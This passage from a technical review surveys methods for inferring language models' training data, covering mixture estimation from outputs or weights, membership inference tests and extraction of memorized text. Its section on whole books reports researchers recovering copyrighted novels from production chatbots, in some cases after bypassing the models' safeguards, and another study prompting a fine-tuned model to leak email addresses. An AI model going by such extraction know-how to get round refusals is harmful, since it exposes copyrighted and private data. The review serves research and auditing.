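If a model began new documents at the rates found in its training data, C4 would look much more common than it was. This may partly explain why LLMSurgeon estimated that books made up 3.4% of OLMo-3's training text when the documented share was 12.6%. It can't explain the low estimates for Stack Exchange, whose posts are short.

The mixture may also change during training. Chen and colleagues describe methods that adjust it in stages, and a model trained this way might generate more text like the data it saw last. Luo and colleagues found that their estimates for Amber varied widely between checkpoints, and suggest that its developers may have added data in stages.

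### Chat-tuned models

The second assumption probably fails for commercial models, which most people can reach only after the developer has trained them to act as assistants. When Mansour and Heckel prompted such models with a single token, they got replies like "Hello, how can I help you?" instead of a random piece of training text. Luo and colleagues warn that chat training may shift a model's output away from its pretraining mixture.

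*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) measured what models write when the prompt names no topic. The output of OpenAI's gpt-oss models was 27.1% programming and 24.6% mathematics. Llama models most often wrote literary text, at 9.1%, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions.

An observer who read these figures as pretraining shares would conclude that over half of gpt-oss's training text was code and mathematics. OpenAI describes a focus on STEM and coding, but later training on problems in those subjects would also lead the model to generate this much code and mathematics. The confusion matrix can't separate the two explanations, because it corrects only the classifier's mistakes. If chat training raised the share of code in a model's output from 10% to 27%, LLMSurgeon would correctly estimate that share at 27%, but the observer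 would be wrong to take it as the pretraining share.

Chat training also narrows the range of topics a model writes about. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sampled 50 completions of each of eight vague prompts from a base model and from its chat-tuned version. The chat-tuned version returned to the same few topics more often on every prompt.

Prompt wording also matters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment with open-ended survey questions, such as which city the respondent lives in. Using ten paraphrases of a question instead of repeating one version at least roughly doubled the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers on four out of five questions. Changing the spacing and punctuation made little difference. Even base models are sensitive to prompt style. LLMSurgeon's accuracy on OLMo-1B dropped from 94%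 with neutral prompts to 23% with prompts that asked for explanatory writing.

Asking a chatbot to continue a passage doesn't solve the problem. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found that chat-tuned models tended to analyze or summarize the passage unless a system prompt told them to continue it. Even when a model does continue the passage, the observer's choice of passage determines the domain of the generated text.

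When a developer also publishes the base model, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, an observer can sample from it instead. For a model available only as a chatbot, no one has shown that generated text reveals the pretraining mixture.

The output of chat-tuned models may reflect their fine-tuning data more than their pretraining data. Mansour and Heckel gave seven chat models the same prompts from OpenHermes, a public fine-tuning dataset, and trained a classifier to tell each pair of models apart. The classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, barely better than chance, but it separated the other pairs fairly well. A much larger classifier reduced the error for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to 30%. These two models were easier to tell apart on prompts from two other collections.

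The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have trained on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such training makes a model harder to distinguish from GPT-4o, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 GPT-4o answers. The larger classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This result makes their explanation possible, but two models could also become similar by training on the same public chatbot transcripts.

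### Recovering a fine-tuning mixture from weights

An observer who has the weights of both a base model and its fine-tuned version doesn't need to sample text from the model. The difference between the two sets of weights is the total change from fine-tuning, and each training example moves the weights in a particular direction. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each domain.

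They first create a series of artificial checkpoints by blending the two sets of weights, since developers rarely publish the real ones. In the simplest version, the checkpoint at step $t$ is

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-a_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + a_t\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

where $a_t$ rises from near 0 to near 1. The direction from there to the finished model is $v_t = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \tilde\theta_t$. For a sample text $i$ whose domain they know, they compute the gradient $g_i$ of the model's loss at the checkpoint and the score

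$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-g_i \cdot v_t}{|v_t|}$$

A high score means training on the sample would move the model's weights towards their final values. The method rescales the scores at each checkpoint and averages them by domain.

The last step turns these averages into shares. The label-free version does this with a fixed formula, while the supervised version uses a small network that Huang and colleagues trained on other fine-tuned models with known mixtures.

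The WARP experiments used two old, small models, BERT and GPT-2, and four text classification datasets. The domains were the classes in each dataset, such as news topics or star ratings. For every dataset and model, 40 copies were fine-tuned on different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table gives the average error in a class's share, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points. The WARP columns use the supervised version and the blending method with the lowest average error for each model.

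| Dataset | Classes | BERT: WARP | BERT: membership tests | GPT-2: WARP | GPT-2: membership tests | Assuming equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.220 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| Yelp | 5 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.091 | 0.149 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.069 |
| Average | | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.141 | 0.154 |

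WARP is more accurate on average, but the aggregated membership tests were more accurate in four of the eight cases. Huang and colleagues write that the label-free version outperforms all baselines, but its average error on BERT was 0.086, worse than the membership tests' 0.063. On GPT-2 its average error was 0.127, better than theirs. The membership tests had an advantage, however, because the researchers set the tests' threshold to maximize accuracy, which an outsider could do only by knowing which examples the developer had used.

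Each of the supervised version's small networks learned from 32 fine-tuned models, so applying this version to a large model would mean fine-tuning that model dozens of times on known mixtures. Both versions need labeled samples from the source that the developer drew on. WARP also can't be applied directly to pretraining, which starts from random weights that developers seldom release.

### Finding documents that would have the same effect

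Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, also start from a base model and its fine-tuned version, but they look for documents instead of shares. They search a large public collection for texts that would together move the base model towards the fine-tuned one if used as training data. To save computation, they calculate gradients only for the last layer. They add documents one at a time because picking those with the highest individual scores produced many near-duplicates.

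They judged the result by training the base model on 1,000 selected documents. For a GPT-2 model that sorts news stories by topic, passages chosen at random from Wikipedia gave 65.6% accuracy, the selected passages 80.1% and the original training data 88.3%. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, perplexity fell from 3.3 with random passages to 2.3 with selected ones, against 2.0 for the original data. (Lower perplexity means better predictions.)

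However, passages that work as substitutes need not resemble the real data. In the Llama experiment, the selected passages shared 85.0% of their vocabulary with the true training text, while random ones shared 85.1%. A measure of similarity in meaning also barely changed. For the news classifier, the method picked useful Wikipedia passages even though the model had trained on news. An observer who treated that selection as a list of probable sources would wrongly name Wikipedia.

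### Networks and chatbots that read weights

Another approach is to train a network to predict the data mixture from a model's weights. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) did this for a large set of tiny language models they had trained on different mixtures of Shakespeare, simple children's stories and Wikipedia.

The main difficulty is that many sets of weights describe the same model. Reordering the neurons in a layer, for example, changes the order of the weights but not the model's behavior. Wolanowsky and colleagues therefore represent each model as a graph, which stays the same when neurons are reordered. Their average error was about 12 percentage points for each of the three shares, compared with 20 for a network that took the weights as a plain list.

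Predictions got worse when they removed the input and output embedding tables, which fits the link between row length and token frequency in OLMo.

The models in this experiment had 90,000 to 150,000 parameters. gpt-oss-120b has almost 800,000 times as many as the largest. The approach also requires a population of similar models with known mixtures, which nobody could afford to train at commercial scale. Wolanowsky and colleagues present the task as a small-scale proxy for auditing real models.

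A general-purpose chatbot doesn't need such a population. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small models that predict text one character at a time. One was trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Kundu had removed the layers that connect each model to characters, leaving 7.1 million weights from the middle of each. Claude could analyze these with its own code but couldn't run the models.

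Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts to identify the language of the training text, so it was right only in the five attempts on the English model. Every time, it picked out the component that the model uses to copy repeated text, and it also recognized all 10 of the untrained networks in Kundu's wider study. Claude could find structure in the weights, but it failed to identify the training data from them and gave a likely guess instead.

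Kundu was repeating an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues gave similar weights to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts, two for each of three models. Always answering "English" can't produce that result, so the middle layers may well contain the information. But Takehi and colleagues reported no controls or grading rules, and the two studies used different networks and different chatbots. Even a reliable answer would identify only the main language of a model trained on one kind of text, not the shares of each kind of text in a mixture.

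### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | What else the observer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSurgeon | Generated text, preferably from a base model | Labeled text for every domain | Shares of listed domains |
| Data Proportion Detection | Text generated from the start token | Labeled text, and a fitted mixing law for the full method | Shares of listed domains |
| WARP | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Labeled samples from the same source; for the supervised version, many fine-tuned models | Shares of the fine-tuning data |
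| Morris and colleagues' selection | Weights before and after fine-tuning | A large public collection of text | Substitute documents |
| Graph metanetworks | All weights | Many similar models with known mixtures | Shares of three collections |
| Asking a chatbot | Some or all weights | Nothing | A guess at the main language |

All of these methods require the model's output or its weights, so someone who has only a feature catalog can't use them. A customer of a closed chatbot can generate text but can't rely on its proportions to estimate the data mixture. If the developer has published a catalog, its features might suggest domains to add to the classifier's list.

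Anyone with a base model's weights can roughly estimate its largest training sources by sampling text from it, without a dictionary. A dictionary would be most useful for the sources that sampling misses, such as the arXiv papers and Stack Exchange posts in LLaMA-1's training text. Researchers could test this on the models that Luo and colleagues used, since those models' data mixtures are documented.

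## Membership tests and extraction of memorized text

Sampling a model's output may show that books made up much of its training text, but not which books. To find out whether a particular document was included, an investigator can use membership inference or data extraction.

### Testing the loss on a document

Training makes a model better at predicting its training text, so its loss on a document should be lower if that text included the document. For a document $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss is

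$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The simplest test calls the document a member of the training text if its loss is below a threshold.

This test often fails because some documents are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. A new software license full of stock phrases can have a lower loss than a diary from the model's own training text. Investigators therefore calibrate the test against a reference model whose training text did not include the document:

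$$R(x) = L(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Suppose the model's loss is 1.2 on the license and 2.9 on the diary, while the reference model's losses are 1.2 and 3.3. An investigator using the model's loss alone would pick the license. The calibrated score is 0 for the license and −0.4 for the diary, so an investigator using it would correctly pick the diary.

Outsiders seldom have a good reference model, which would need to be trained on text much like the developer's but without the document. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes some substitutes. One divides the loss by the document's compressed size to adjust for repetitive text, which compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, because unfamiliar text tends to contain a few words that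 the model predicts poorly.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Researchers usually report a test's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC averages over every threshold, including many at which the test would wrongly flag far too many non-members. A more useful figure is the share of members the test finds when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, such as 1%.

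Two hypothetical tests show the difference. Test A gives members slightly higher scores on average, and the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. Test B identifies 40% of members with certainty and scores everything else at random. Both have an AUC of 70%. An investigator applies them to 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training text.

| | Test A | Test B |
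|---|---|---|
| AUC | 70% | 70% |
| Members found at a 1% false-alarm rate | 6% | 41% |
| Real members among the flagged documents | 6 of 105 | 41 of 140 |

About 19 of every 20 membership claims based on Test A would be false. Test B is far from perfect, but it finds seven times as many members with the same number of false positives.

### How benchmarks gave away the answer

To evaluate a membership test, researchers need documents that they know were or weren't in a model's training text. Commercial developers don't provide lists of their training documents, so researchers have often relied on dates. The WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia text from before a model's release as members and later text as non-members. A test can then score well by picking up new events and names, even if it can't detect whether a document was in the training text.

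Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, note that several tests had AUCs of about 80% when members and non-members were split by date. Current tests often barely beat guessing when both groups come from the same distribution.

*ReCaLL* (Xie, Wang et al., 2024) measured how much harder a document becomes to predict when an unrelated text precedes it, and reported the best results on WikiMIA at the time. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun et al., 2026) later ran the ReCaLL test on Pythia-6.9B and found an AUC of 92% on WikiMIA but only 56% on MIMIR, a benchmark that draws members and non-members from the same sources in the Pile.

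Differences in topic, popularity or formatting can cause the same error, and two controls help to catch it. Researchers can train a classifier on the documents without access to the model. If the classifier separates the two groups, a membership test could score well on the benchmark without detecting which documents the model trained on. Researchers can also run the membership test on a model that trained on neither group, where a sound test should score about 50%.

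Even with well-matched groups, membership can be hard to define. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, point out that a non-member may share much of its wording with the training text, and that a lightly edited copy of a member no longer matches exactly. If fifty newspapers print the same agency report, leaving out one newspaper's archive hardly changes what the model learns from the report.

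### The best tests in 2025 and 2026

To see how well a membership test could work under good conditions, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2 on random parts of C4. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For their main attacks, they used 128 reference models per target. Each document was in the training text of some reference models but not others, so they could estimate how its loss is distributed in both cases. They then compared how likely the target model's loss would be under each distribution:

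$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(L(x) \mid x \text{ in the training text})}{p(L(x) \mid x \text{ not in the training text})}$$

The random split removes any systematic difference in date or topic. When the models trained on each document once, the AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters, at 69.9%, and only 55.3% for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference. Poor calibration therefore doesn't fully explain the weak results of tests that use less compute.

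Repeating a document in training makes it easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained two models of the same size on the same number of tokens. The membership test's AUC was 62.0% for the model trained once on every document and 74.4% for the model trained twice on half of them. An encyclopedia that a developer repeats several times in training may therefore be easier to detect than ordinary web pages.

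An outsider could not run this test on a commercial model, because it requires many reference models with the same architecture and similar training text. The results also might not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

Yin and colleagues looked for traces of training data that don't appear in a model's ordinary outputs. They gave an open model the beginning of a document and used reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resembled the real one or any of several decoys. They hypothesized that a model learns to reconstruct a document more easily if it was already trained on it. The method, called ADRA+, requires the model's weights. The table compares its AUC with that of the loss alone.

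| Documents | Model | How the non-members differ | ADRA+ | Loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | Olmo 3 7B | Later date | 92.4% | 71.1% |
| Passages from books | Llama 2 7B | Later date | 78.4% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia articles | Qwen2-7B | Other versions of articles, chosen to limit the effect of date | 60.6% | 45.7% |

ADRA+ did better than the older tests in all three cases, but it beat guessing by only about 11 points where the researchers limited the effect of date. Loss alone did slightly worse than guessing.

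One of their highest scores, an AUC of 98.4%, came from using a simpler version of the method on a model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, to separate R1's text from text by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the two sets of text came from different models, a model that had only picked up R1's style could produce the same result. The test might therefore help identify which model a developer used as a teacher, but it doesn't show that a particular solution was in the training data.

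Ke and colleagues improved the cheaper kind of test, which needs only the model's probabilities for each token. They adjust the loss for the model's own uncertainty:

$$C(x) = L(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

Here $H(x)$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the document, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. On the license, the model gives nearly all the probability to one next word at each step, so a low loss is weak evidence of training. A low loss on the diary is stronger evidence, because the model spreads probability over many possible words. The adjustment raised the average AUC by up to 3.5% and the share of members found at a 5% false-alarm rate by up to 5.1%.

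*Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts membership tests to Python. The method ignores tokens that Python's grammar requires or strongly favors, such as a closing bracket, because they reveal little about who wrote the code. This improved the AUC by an average of 15.4% over earlier methods.

However, their benchmark still separates the groups by date. The members came from the Pile and the non-members from GitHub repositories created after 1 January 2024. The researchers also sampled the members at random but took the non-members from the repositories with the most stars, so the two groups may differ in quality and style as well as age.

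### Membership tests in copyright disputes

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US court ruled on training with copyrighted books without technical tests of the model. The court relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions, according to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026). In that paper, Ertan, Böge and colleagues ask whether a membership test could serve as evidence when a developer admits nothing.

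They imagine a dispute in which a judge can't see the training text and the developer may have paraphrased it before training. In their view, a reliable test should give nearly the same score $A$ to a document $x$ and to any rewriting $T(x)$ that keeps its meaning:

$$|A(x) - A(T(x))| < \varepsilon$$

To see whether existing membership tests still work on paraphrased training data, Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a set of documents and, separately, on paraphrases of them, then applied nine tests. The tests had some success when the model had trained on the original wording but were much less accurate when it had trained on paraphrases. They conclude that such tests are not enough on their own to establish that a developer used a copyrighted work.

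In this experiment, the researchers used a public sparse autoencoder for a different model, Gemma 2B, to check that each paraphrase kept the original's meaning. They did not use its features to test membership.

Paraphrasing mainly causes missed detections, which protect a developer who has used a text but give no reason to doubt a positive result. False alarms are a more serious problem for anyone presenting a positive result in court. Ertan and colleagues also note that a threshold may keep false alarms rare on one kind of text but not on another.

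### Tests based on neurons, attention and gradients

An observer with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, start with 100 documents from the training text and 100 from outside it. They call a neuron a "member neuron" if it is active more than 1.5 times as often on the first group as on the second, and a "non-member neuron" in the reverse case. If $s_{\text{mem}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{non}}(x)$ are the shares of these neurons that a new document activates, averaged over the most informative layers, its score is

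$$\frac{s_{\text{mem}}(x)}{s_{\text{non}}(x)}$$

The test had an AUC between 92.1% and 99.7% on news articles, between 71.6% and 75.8% on WikiMIA, and between 57.2% and 59.3% on arXiv abstracts.

Tang and colleagues built the news benchmark from articles that all date from August 2017, to avoid the date problem. They created the non-members by having software alter half of the articles, either by translating them into French and back, replacing some of the words or rewriting the whole text. This introduces a new difference between the groups, because software altered only the non-members. Neurons that respond to machine-altered text could separate the groups even in a model that had never seen any of the articles.

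The main experiments don't include such a model as a control. The low scores on arXiv abstracts fit this explanation, although Tang and colleagues suggest that technical text is harder for a model to memorize.

Zaree and colleagues train a classifier on attention, the mechanism by which each token in a text draws on earlier ones. The classifier uses either how attention patterns change from layer to layer or how they shift when the researchers alter the text slightly. The table compares this method's AUC on Pythia-6.9B with that of the older tests.

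| Test | WikiMIA | MIMIR, average | MIMIR, code from GitHub | MIMIR, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, altered text | 98% | 87% | 100% | 71% |
| Attention, layer to layer | 99% | 75% | 89% | 56% |
| ReCaLL | 92% | 56% | 74% | 52% |
| Perplexity | 64% | 70% | 88% | 54% |

The 71% score on web pages is more informative than the near-perfect scores. On GitHub code, even perplexity, which depends only on the loss, reached 88%. Either Pythia memorized code far better than web pages, or the two groups of code files differ in some way unrelated to whether Pythia was trained on them.

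Zaree and colleagues also tested versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed. The score on code stayed at 99%, though it should have fallen if the model had memorized files because they were repeated. This is some evidence that the groups of files differ, and a classifier trained on the files alone could help settle whether they do.

Both methods need documents already known to be in the training text. If the training set is secret, an investigator might use famous web pages as known members, but testing a newspaper archive against them would compare different kinds of text.

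In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights by one small step that makes a given answer less likely, then measure how far its activations move. They report that this test works much better than earlier ones. They created members by fine-tuning models on question-answer pairs, and used questions about later events or questions with wrong answers as non-members.

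A detector could succeed on the wrong answers just by measuring whether the model represents an answer as true, a distinction it may have encoded before fine-tuning. Running the test on the original models would show how much of the result comes from this. The researchers also describe the effect inconsistently. In the abstract, activations move less for training examples than for other text, but in the introduction they move more.

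### Could dictionary features detect membership?

*G-Drift MIA* tests for membership partly by measuring the model's activity along a fixed direction. Ranjan and colleagues used a random direction but suggest that one from a sparse autoencoder might reveal more. No published membership test appears to use dictionary features.

Such a test would be easy to build by replacing the neurons in Tang and colleagues' method with features, but there are two reasons to expect little from it. First, a dictionary represents patterns that recur across many passages, and whatever is peculiar to one document probably ends up in the reconstruction error. Second, an observer with the weights also has the full activations, so using only the features discards information. Features could still help if they made a weak signal easier to learn from a few hundred examples.

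Researchers could check this on Pythia by comparing membership tests based on features, raw activations and loss, using members and non-members from the same sources. They would also need to run the tests on a copy of the model with random weights as a control.

A dictionary might also reveal which documents were in its own training text, because it may reconstruct passages it was trained on slightly better than others. For Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope, this would test whether a document was in a sample of text from the developer. The effect is likely to be very small, since each passage is a tiny part of the dictionary's training text. Nobody appears to have looked for it.

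### What counts as memorized text

Extraction gives more direct evidence. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a sequence of $n$ tokens from the training text is $(n,k)$-memorized if the model, given the first $k$ tokens and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduces the rest exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which sets $n$ to 100 and $k$ to 50.

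A match is stronger evidence that a passage was in the training data when the passage is harder to predict. If the model's first choice is right with probability $q$ at each token of a passage it has never seen, independently of the other tokens, the probability of reproducing 50 tokens is $q^{50}$.

| Chance of predicting each token | Chance of reproducing 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
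| 80% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 13 |

A match is therefore strong evidence for ordinary prose but weak evidence for a standard license or a numbered list.

### Whole books

According to Ahmed and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues (2025) recovered entire copyrighted books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues used the version without chat training, whose weights anyone can download, so they faced no refusals or output filters.

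Ahmed and colleagues then tested four production models in August and September 2025 through the developers' ordinary APIs, without access to weights or token probabilities. They measured how much of each book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that matched nearly word for word. The table gives the best result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
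|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so these figures don't rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1's weights may encode much more of the book than the 4.0% it produced.

The researchers recovered at least 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two in copyright and two in the public domain. They tried eleven copyrighted books in all, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so even these results probably overstate how much of a typical book an investigator would recover.

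Ahmed and colleagues report that in both US lawsuits decided by the time they wrote, the judges noted that the authors who sued hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In a German case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court found that both a model's output and the text memorized in its weights can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal at the time.

A failed extraction doesn't show that a document was absent from the training text. Models memorize only a small part of that text, and a production model may refuse to reproduce what it has memorized. A membership test can give separate evidence, though it won't necessarily settle the question. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a document's membership and how easily they could extract it.

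### Features linked to memorization

Developers would like to stop models from reciting training text, and some researchers have used internal signals to do so. Zhang and colleagues first look for the tokens at which a model relies on memory. They compare its prediction of each token $x_t$ with that of a reference model that has seen less of the text:

$$\omega_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

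The score $\omega_t$ is the calibrated membership test applied to one token at a time, with the sign reversed. When a model outputs a memorized phone number, $\omega_t$ is large for the digits but near zero for the words before them, which any model could predict. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive score.

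The researchers also checked the score against direct measurements of how much Pythia-6.9B gained from having certain sequences in its training text. The score had an AUC of 95% for identifying the tokens with the largest gains, while the model's confidence had an AUC of 48%, no better than guessing. This comparison avoids the date problem because the researchers varied whether a sequence was in the training text.

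Zhang and colleagues then found directions in the model's activity that indicate when to intervene and used them to suppress recitation. These directions don't come from a dictionary. Finding them requires a reference model and passages from the training text, so the method can't reveal those passages to an outsider who doesn't already have them.

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on emails from the company Enron, then sent it 13,200 prompts asking for people's email addresses. The model gave the correct address for 5.15% of the prompts, or about 680. The researchers ran passages containing email addresses through the model, picked the most active dictionary features and switched them off.

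| Features switched off | Addresses leaked | Average score on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 |
| 100 | 3.72% | 58.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.05 |

Switching off 1,000 individual neurons instead of features left leaks at 2.83%, with a similar score on the general tests. Features therefore worked better for this purpose, but they represent email addresses as a type of content. Stopping nearly all the leaks took about 1,000 of the dictionary's 65,536 features, and no result links a single feature to one person's address or to one email.

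Reduced recitation alone doesn't prove that a feature stores memorized text. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked a chat version of Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 famous novels. In each of 100 runs, they strengthened or weakened one randomly chosen feature. Strong changes worsened the model's recall regardless of the feature, and the researchers found no feature with a special role in memorization.

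The changes disrupted the model's writing in general. Its GPT-2 perplexity was on average 1.9 times as high as without the intervention. When the researchers strengthened a San Francisco feature and asked for the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model described a foggy morning in that city.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder differently, to find which properties of a text are associated with memorization in reward models. These properties include formatting and references. Because they describe kinds of text, they could suggest where to look for memorized material but could not identify which documents the model has memorized.

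Most documents appear far too rarely in the training data to meet the frequency threshold for a feature. A standard software license might appear often enough, but its presence in a developer's data would be unsurprising.

### Evidence about a licensed archive

Suppose that an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer trained a model on a newspaper's paid archive. How far a finding should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the finding is if the developer used the archive:

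$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{archive used})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{archive not used})}$$

The table applies this rule to three findings. The probabilities are illustrative. The second row is based on Test A, and the third on a passage in which the model could predict each token 80% of the time.

| Finding | Chance if the developer used the archive | Chance if it did not | New estimate |
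|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a feature for court reporting | 99% | 95% | 10% |
| The test flags one article from the archive | 6% | 1% | 40% |
| The model reproduces 50 tokens of one article | 1% | 1 in 70,000 | 99% |

Almost any large model would have the feature, so finding it is almost no evidence that the model was trained on the archive. A reproduced passage is much stronger evidence, though the investigator would rarely find one. The 99% figure assumes that the passage appears nowhere outside the archive and that the investigator chose it in advance. An investigator who tries thousands of passages has to allow for chance matches.

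Combining membership tests on many articles may show whether a developer used one collection, although aggregated tests did poorly at estimating whole data mixtures. The investigator must know the false-alarm rate for that collection, however. At a 1% rate, Test A should flag about 10 of 1,000 articles if the developer used none of them and about 60 if the developer used them all. But if the newspaper's formulaic style raises the rate to 6%, the test will flag about 60 even if the developer used none. The newspaper could measure the rate on unpublished drafts from the same period, which no developer could have obtained.

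A feature for familiar names might be more informative than one for court reporting if researchers first calibrate it on open models. A feature catalog could also show that a model was trained on the archive if it included a passage from the model's secret training text that appeared only in the archive. However, the examples in Anthropic's Sonnet catalog came from public datasets.
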